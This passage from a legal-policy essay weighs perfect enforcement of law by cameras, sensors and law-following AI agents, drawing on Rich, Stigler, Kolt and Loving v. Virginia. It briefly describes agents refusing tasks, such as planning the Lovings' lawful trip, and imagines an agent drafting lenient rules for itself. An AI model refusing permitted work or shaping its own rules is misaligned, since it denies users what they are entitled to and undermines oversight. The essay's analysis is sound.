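Storing the history on the user's device protects it better, as it did when Google moved its location records onto phones. If the model also ran on the device, the prompts would never have to leave it. But large models need more computing power than a phone has, so for harder tasks the user would still have to send data to the company.

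Encryption is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app because a model on the company's servers ordinarily has to process the prompt in readable form, while a messaging company can carry encrypted messages it can't read. The chatbot company could still encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user's device holds, and decrypt what it needs while the model is working. Police who later served a warrant on the company would get only scrambled text.

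The same protection would limit what the company could notice. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's first account because its software could read her chats. A provider could scan a conversation while the model was answering and save only the parts its reviewers needed to see. It could still catch an explicit threat, but it would probably miss some users whose intentions become clear only over many conversations.

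These measures protect more of what a user tells an agent than of what the agent does. Even if a provider deleted its records of a clinic booking the same day, the clinic and the bank would still have theirs.

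## The case for and against perfect enforcement

Companies, clinics and banks now keep so many records that officials with access to them could detect far more lawbreaking than they do today. AI agents that refuse illegal tasks could prevent some of it. Taken to the limit, these changes would produce perfect enforcement, in which officials or machines either prevent every violation or detect and punish it. No government is close to this, but every new speed camera or law-following agent is a small step toward it, so it is worth asking whether perfect enforcement is desirable.

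### Preventing a violation and detecting one

People use the term "perfect enforcement" for different things. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, distinguished perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, criticized her for not considering them separately. He focused on prevention and used the term "impossibility structure" for a government requirement that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone. A mandatory device that brakes the car at every red light would be an impossibility structure, but a red-light camera isn't, because a driver can still run the light and pay the fine.

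A developer may also choose, without any government order, to design an AI agent that obeys the law, and the user can still break the law by hand. The table compares what would happen at a red light in each case.

| | If someone wants to run a red light | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory prevention | The car brakes by itself | Nothing, unless the device also reports |
| Detection | The driver runs the light and gets a ticket | The car, the time and the place |
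| A machine designed to obey | A driverless taxi stops, but a person driving an ordinary car can still run the light | Nothing, unless they get the company's records |
| A state that sees everything | The driver runs the light and gets a ticket | This violation and everything else the driver does |

Devices that prevent offenses can also become tools for surveillance. Rich warned that a speed limiter could easily include a GPS tracker, and that governments and companies would push hard to add one because the data would be very useful.

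### What perfect enforcement would achieve

Rich's test case was drunk driving. When he wrote, the federal government and carmakers were developing a sensor that would measure the alcohol in a driver's breath or skin and keep a drunk person from driving. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. Harsher penalties and police checkpoints had helped for years, but the benefits tapered off in the mid-1990s.

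One objection is that sensors make mistakes. Suppose Americans start their cars 500 million times a day and the sensor wrongly blocks one sober driver in a million. Those errors would strand 500 sober people a day, a few of whom might be rushing someone to a hospital. Drunk driving killed at least 27 people a day in 2009, so many voters would probably accept that trade. Engineers could block fewer sober drivers by raising the sensor's threshold, but it would then let more drunk drivers through.

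Prevention would also treat people more equally. Police and prosecutors have to choose which crimes to pursue, and race or personal dislike can influence those choices. A sensor in every car would apply the same test to every driver. Prevention would also spare innocent people from being investigated. Police arrest only about 1% of the drivers they stop at sobriety checkpoints.

Equal detection can still have unequal effects. Chicago's cameras ticketed drivers roughly in proportion to who was on each road, yet majority-Black areas got more tickets per household. A device that kept every car within the speed limit would have produced no speeding tickets in any neighborhood.

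Perfect enforcement could also remove officials' power to single people out, which they have because they act on only a few of the violations people commit. If every speeder is fined, an officer can't pick one. But this works only if punishment keeps up with detection. If new cameras and records revealed a million violations a year in a town whose courts could handle 5,000, officials would have to ignore 99.5% of them. They could choose which 5,000 to prosecute however they liked, with good evidence against nearly everyone. They would have more discretion than a police officer has today, who at least has to follow a car until the driver makes a mistake.

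*Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* argues that police are getting tools that can find contraband without examining anything innocent. If these tools keep improving, the government could eventually detect and punish every illegal act without violating the Fourth Amendment as courts now read it.

*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes an imaginary technology, the Watcher, that immediately reports who committed virtually every crime. The essay suggests that legislators might take over some of the discretion that prosecutors now have. They could, for example, vote on which violations to ignore, and voters could then object. However, the essay expresses doubt that perfect surveillance would make the law itself better.

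### A fine meant for one violation in a hundred

Economists usually ask how much enforcement is worth paying for. Becker (1968) asked how many offenses society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished, and admitted that this was a strange way to put the question. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, answered that society should aim for as much compliance as it thinks it can afford. His "one decisive reason" to stop short of complete enforcement was cost. With enough officers, police could identify almost every speeding car, but it would be enormously expensive.

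Cheap sensors weaken that reason. They also change the size of the penalty people effectively face. As a first approximation, Stigler wrote, what deters someone is the expected punishment:

expected punishment = probability of punishment × size of the punishment

A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has an expected cost of $100. A $200 fine for a violation that police detect 1% of the time has an expected cost of $2. If detection becomes certain and the fine stays at $200, the expected cost rises a hundredfold.

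| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $200 fine | Fine that keeps the expected cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $200 |
| 10% | $20 | $20 |
| 50% | $100 | $4 |
| 100% | $200 | $2 |

At a 1% chance of detection, a driver who commits this violation 300 times a year can expect about three fines, or $600. If detection were certain and the driver's behavior didn't change, the total would be $60,000. Cutting the fine to $2 would bring the total back to $600. It would also be fairer, because the total would no longer depend on luck. With 1% detection, about 5% of such drivers would go a whole year without a fine, and about 8% would get six or more.

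Similarly, in Fresno, California, the city in the Cato Institute's brief, fines for water-use violations jumped once smart meters began detecting them.

The argument assumes that legislators chose $200 because they knew police would catch few people. Often they may not have considered the detection rate, or they may have wanted more deterrence than they got. If each violation does $20 worth of harm, an expected fine of $2 is too low and a certain fine of $200 is too high. If detection were certain, legislators could set the fine at $20. The argument is therefore a good reason to change penalties before automating enforcement, but a weak reason not to automate it at all.

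But some penalties can't shrink that way. People can lose their jobs over a conviction however small the fine is, and license points are hard to divide into hundredths. For the smallest violations, it may be better to have no penalty. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models authorities who monitor minor and serious versions of an act at the same rate, and concludes that they should legalize some of the most minor ones. People also need a reason to prefer the lesser offense. Stigler's example was a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000.

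Legislators may not want to make these changes. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a Maryland interstate where driving at the posted 55 mph would risk a rear-end collision. He calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", since the laws satisfy the activists who demanded them. Automation would make that compromise harder to maintain, because legislators would have to pick a limit they were willing to enforce.

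This arithmetic doesn't apply to a machine that obeys the law, because it incurs no fines, but its obedience can still inconvenience its users. For example, a passenger whose driverless taxi does 55 mph instead of 65 on a 20-mile freeway trip loses a little over three minutes.

### Breaking a law to change it

In June 1958, Richard Loving, a white man, and Mildred Jeter, a woman of Black and Native American descent, married in Washington, D.C., because their home state of Virginia banned interracial marriage. They returned to Virginia to live, and a few weeks later the sheriff arrested them in their bedroom. They pleaded guilty, and the judge suspended their one-year jail sentences on the condition that they leave the state for 25 years. They later challenged their convictions, and in 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the ban.

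Rich uses *Loving v. Virginia* to argue that breaking an unjust law may be the best way to challenge it, and sometimes the only way. Courts also struck down Texas's bans on flag burning and on private gay sex after people appealed their convictions.

The sheriff caught the Lovings, but their convictions let them challenge Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and the Supreme Court struck it down. AI agents that obeyed the law would have been a bigger obstacle than detection. An agent in Virginia would have refused to apply for a marriage license. It would probably also have refused to plan the trip to Washington, because Virginia made it a crime to leave the state for such a marriage and then return. An agent that tried to predict how the courts would rule would have been no more help, since Virginia's highest court had upheld the ban in 1955. But the Lovings could have planned the trip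 and driven there themselves. Agents could have prevented the marriage only if the couple had no other way to travel or to get a license.

Compliant agents would probably have delayed the end of Virginia's ban on interracial marriage rather than prevented it. Andrea Perez and Sylvester Davis defeated a similar law in California without breaking it. After a county clerk refused them a marriage license, they sued, and the state's supreme court struck down the ban in *Perez v. Sharp* (1948).

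Perez and Davis, though, had an official to sue and knew why he had turned them down. Rich worries that prevention hides the law, because there is no trial for people to argue about and someone may not realize that the government is stopping her. If a travel app shows no trips to Washington, a couple has little to challenge in court. An agent that cites the law behind each refusal would make a challenge much easier.

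People have also long argued that strict enforcement helps reform. Ulysses S. Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that nothing was so effective in getting bad laws repealed as "their stringent execution". The seat belt interlock of the 1970s supports his view, since it annoyed nearly every driver and Congress got rid of it within a year. But strict enforcement works best as a route to repeal when a law burdens most voters. Enforcing Virginia's marriage ban more strictly would have hurt a small number of couples without affecting anyone else.

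### Civil disobedience

Unlike the Lovings, who broke the law because they wanted to be married, people who practice civil disobedience break it to make a point, so they need others to see them do it. Civil rights activists sat at segregated lunch counters and let the police arrest them for trespassing. A post from Stanford CIS (2010), a center for internet law, describes such protests in a world where breaking the law is impossible. In that world, Rosa Parks never gets to the front of the bus, and Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail for refusing to pay a tax, has it deducted from his paycheck.

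Detection alone wouldn't have stopped the sit-ins, because the activists weren't hiding. But a state that saw everything could have stopped the activists earlier, while they were still raising money and recruiting volunteers. Kolt warns that AI agents could police online conversations ruthlessly, and that people who want to challenge a law might be punished before they could get their case to court.

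The Stanford post also raises the best objection to this argument. If we could make murder impossible, almost nobody would refuse for the sake of protest, which suggests that the real complaint is about bad laws. Mulligan argued that people who dislike a law should object to the law and judge the technology separately. Rich disagreed because when technology makes a violation impossible, people may also learn to comply without thinking, even with rules that don't matter much.

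Rich seems right about laws that people still argue over. Nobody can be sure which of today's laws will seem as wrong in fifty years as Virginia's marriage ban does now, and a bad law is harder to notice once nobody can break it. Making murder or drunk driving impossible carries much less of this risk.

### Mercy

Some violations deserve forgiveness even when the law is a good one. Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty to leave some laws unenforced, even when the laws are just and it can afford to enforce them, though stronger reasons can override this duty. Oei and Ring (2019), in *Falling Short in the Data Age*, use the phrase "space to fall short" for the leeway people have when authorities overlook bad behavior.

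The human review that Hartzog and colleagues recommend would preserve some of that leeway. In Modesto, California, a police officer reviewed every red-light camera case and threw out about 20%, often because a photograph was unclear or the violation was very slight. Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic tickets unless an officer or parking attendant saw the violation in person and issued the ticket at the scene.

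Iowa City's rule brings back the roadside encounter that Joh wanted to eliminate. Officers who can grant mercy can also refuse it, and American police have long granted it unevenly. Hartzog and colleagues concede that keeping human judgment will often mean keeping the problems of police discretion. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) suggest another kind of limit, a cap on the number of searches and seizures in a given period. A cap would reduce the number of people subjected to them, but police would still choose which people.

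Legislators could write some of the mercy into the rules instead. Stigler thought first-time offenders didn't need heavy penalties because they may have broken the law almost by accident and are unlikely to do it again. A machine could give every first offender a warning, whatever their race. The rules couldn't cover every good excuse, so people would still need someone to appeal to.

That person also has to be willing to overrule the machine. Hartzog and colleagues cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's decision even when they suspect a malfunction. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at a home in Tennessee after AI linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She was in jail until December 24, when a judge dismissed the charges, according to Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. Stigler counted such mistakes as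 a cost of enforcement and thought that, in principle, the state should repay acquitted defendants for the cost of their defense. This would give governments a financial reason to check a match before making an arrest.

When a system only detects violations, an official can show mercy later by canceling the ticket, but a system that prevents them has to allow exceptions immediately, because a driver taking an injured person to the hospital can't wait for an appeal. An override button would solve this, but Rich points out that any exception for emergencies is open to abuse. A device could record each use of the override for someone to review, though the system would then be detecting violations again instead of preventing them.

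### Who would control it

Kolt also warns that AI-enabled enforcement could give "unprecedented legal power" to the people who control the agents, who would no longer depend on thousands of officials willing to carry out their orders. Authoritarian governments could use agents to stifle dissent. Companies could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others, depending on what was good for business.

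For example, a company might sell bookkeeping agents to restaurants and also supply the agents that check restaurants' tax returns for the government. It could make the checking agents more lenient on returns that its own software had prepared. Restaurants with a different bookkeeper would then face stricter enforcement, even though the law was the same for everyone and no official had decided to treat them differently.

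Agents might also help write the rules that apply to them. Kolt imagines one drafting lenient cryptocurrency regulations so that it can trade more freely. Anthropic already credits several Claude models with helping to write the constitution that guides Claude's behavior, which is a mild precedent. Guenther's *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* describes a similar circularity in regulation. If governments use AI to perfect both the law and compliance with it, regulating AI will itself depend on AI.

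One reply is that software is easier to inspect than a police officer's thinking, because an auditor can read an AI agent's instructions and test it on thousands of cases. A legislature could also have one body write the instructions, another run the agents and a third audit them. This is a reasonable answer if the auditors do their job, but often nobody reviews even the search logs of license plate readers.

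The danger also depends on whether enforcement works through refusal or surveillance. Whoever controls a law-following agent can make it refuse a task. The refusal may be unfair or expensive, but the user can often do the task by hand or switch to another agent. If a government records everything people do, they can't switch to another one, and whoever directs its agents can look up any person's violations and decide whether to punish them.

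Even well-meaning controllers would need some way to tell when they were enforcing too much. Stigler noticed this problem long before AI. In fiscal 1966, the Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to check the labels on furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases. He complained that agencies used such numbers to ask for more money but had no criterion for how much enforcement was right and did not fully count the costs they imposed on the people they regulated. An agency run by AI could report millions of violations a year, and voters would still not know whether punishing those violations had done any good.
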